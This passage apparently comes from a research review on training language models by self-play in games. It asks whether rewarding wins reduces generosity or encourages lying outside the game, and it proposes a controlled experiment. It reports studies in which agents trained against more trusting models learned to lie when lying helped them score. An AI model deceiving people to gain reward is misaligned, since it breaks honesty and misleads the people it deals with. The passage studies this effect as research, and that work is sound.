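Researchers mainly want this training to improve general reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other subjects rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that a win or loss alone doesn't identify reasoning that is useful elsewhere, since a player can win with tricks that work only in one game. Its method gives more weight to games in which the model reasons in ways that could apply to other problems.

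In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new kinds of zero-sum game and expanded the collection to 336 variants. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing these games, which raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then raised it to 64.9%, so most of the improvement came from imitation rather than from training to win. The model may also have picked up the larger model's social habits, so any change in its generosity could be due to imitation too.

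### Does training to win change behaviour outside the game?

These zero-sum projects focus on reasoning tests and competitive games, so their results can't show whether a model trained to win becomes less generous with money. In theory, the effect depends on the type of game. Ordinary altruism doesn't affect play in a two-player zero-sum game, so rewarding wins there creates no direct pressure to reduce it. In a social dilemma, giving up points for someone else lowers the reward unless it brings better treatment later, so training directly discourages unconditional kindness. Training on either kind of game could reduce inequity aversion, because a player who prefers a draw to a win scores less.

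Training can still have effects that the reward doesn't require. A model might learn a habit of working out its own best payoff, and do this even when someone asks it to share money. Liu and colleagues found calculations of expected value in 78% of game transcripts late in training, and in 28% of the model's solutions to maths problems. Li and Shirado found that models usually gave less when they reasoned before answering, so a habit of calculating payoffs might also reduce giving.

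Zhang and colleagues' work on Llama also makes some spillover between games plausible. Their "generous" vector affected several games at once, so training that weakened the same internal features in one social dilemma could lower gifts in the dictator game. But habits don't always carry over. Liu and colleagues trained models on a single game each. When these models played one another at Pig Dice, which none of them had trained on, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%.

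The evidence on lying is also mixed. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 check the messages and proposals in semi-competitive games for false statements about values, impossible proposals and broken agreements. The rate of these problems fell from 27% to 6% during training, perhaps mostly because the model made fewer mistakes. In self-play, Piche and colleagues' models were honest about their hands, but both claimed all the coins anyway, so lying would have gained them nothing. Their agents trained against larger, more trusting models learned to lie. Rewarding models for points seems to encourage lying when it helps them score, but neither experiment tested whether the trained models also lied outside the game.

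To measure spillover, researchers could train three copies of the same assistant, one on zero-sum games, one on social dilemmas and one on maths problems. They could then compare how much each copy gives in the dictator game before and after training, both with and without written reasoning. The maths copy would serve as a control, because the *COOPSHIFT* experiments found that a model's cooperation can change even after training that has nothing to do with sharing. If only the copy trained on social dilemmas gave less, the reward for selfish choices would be the likely cause. If the zero-sum copy also gave less than the maths copy, it would have learned from competing to be less generous, which the rules of a zero-sum game don't require.
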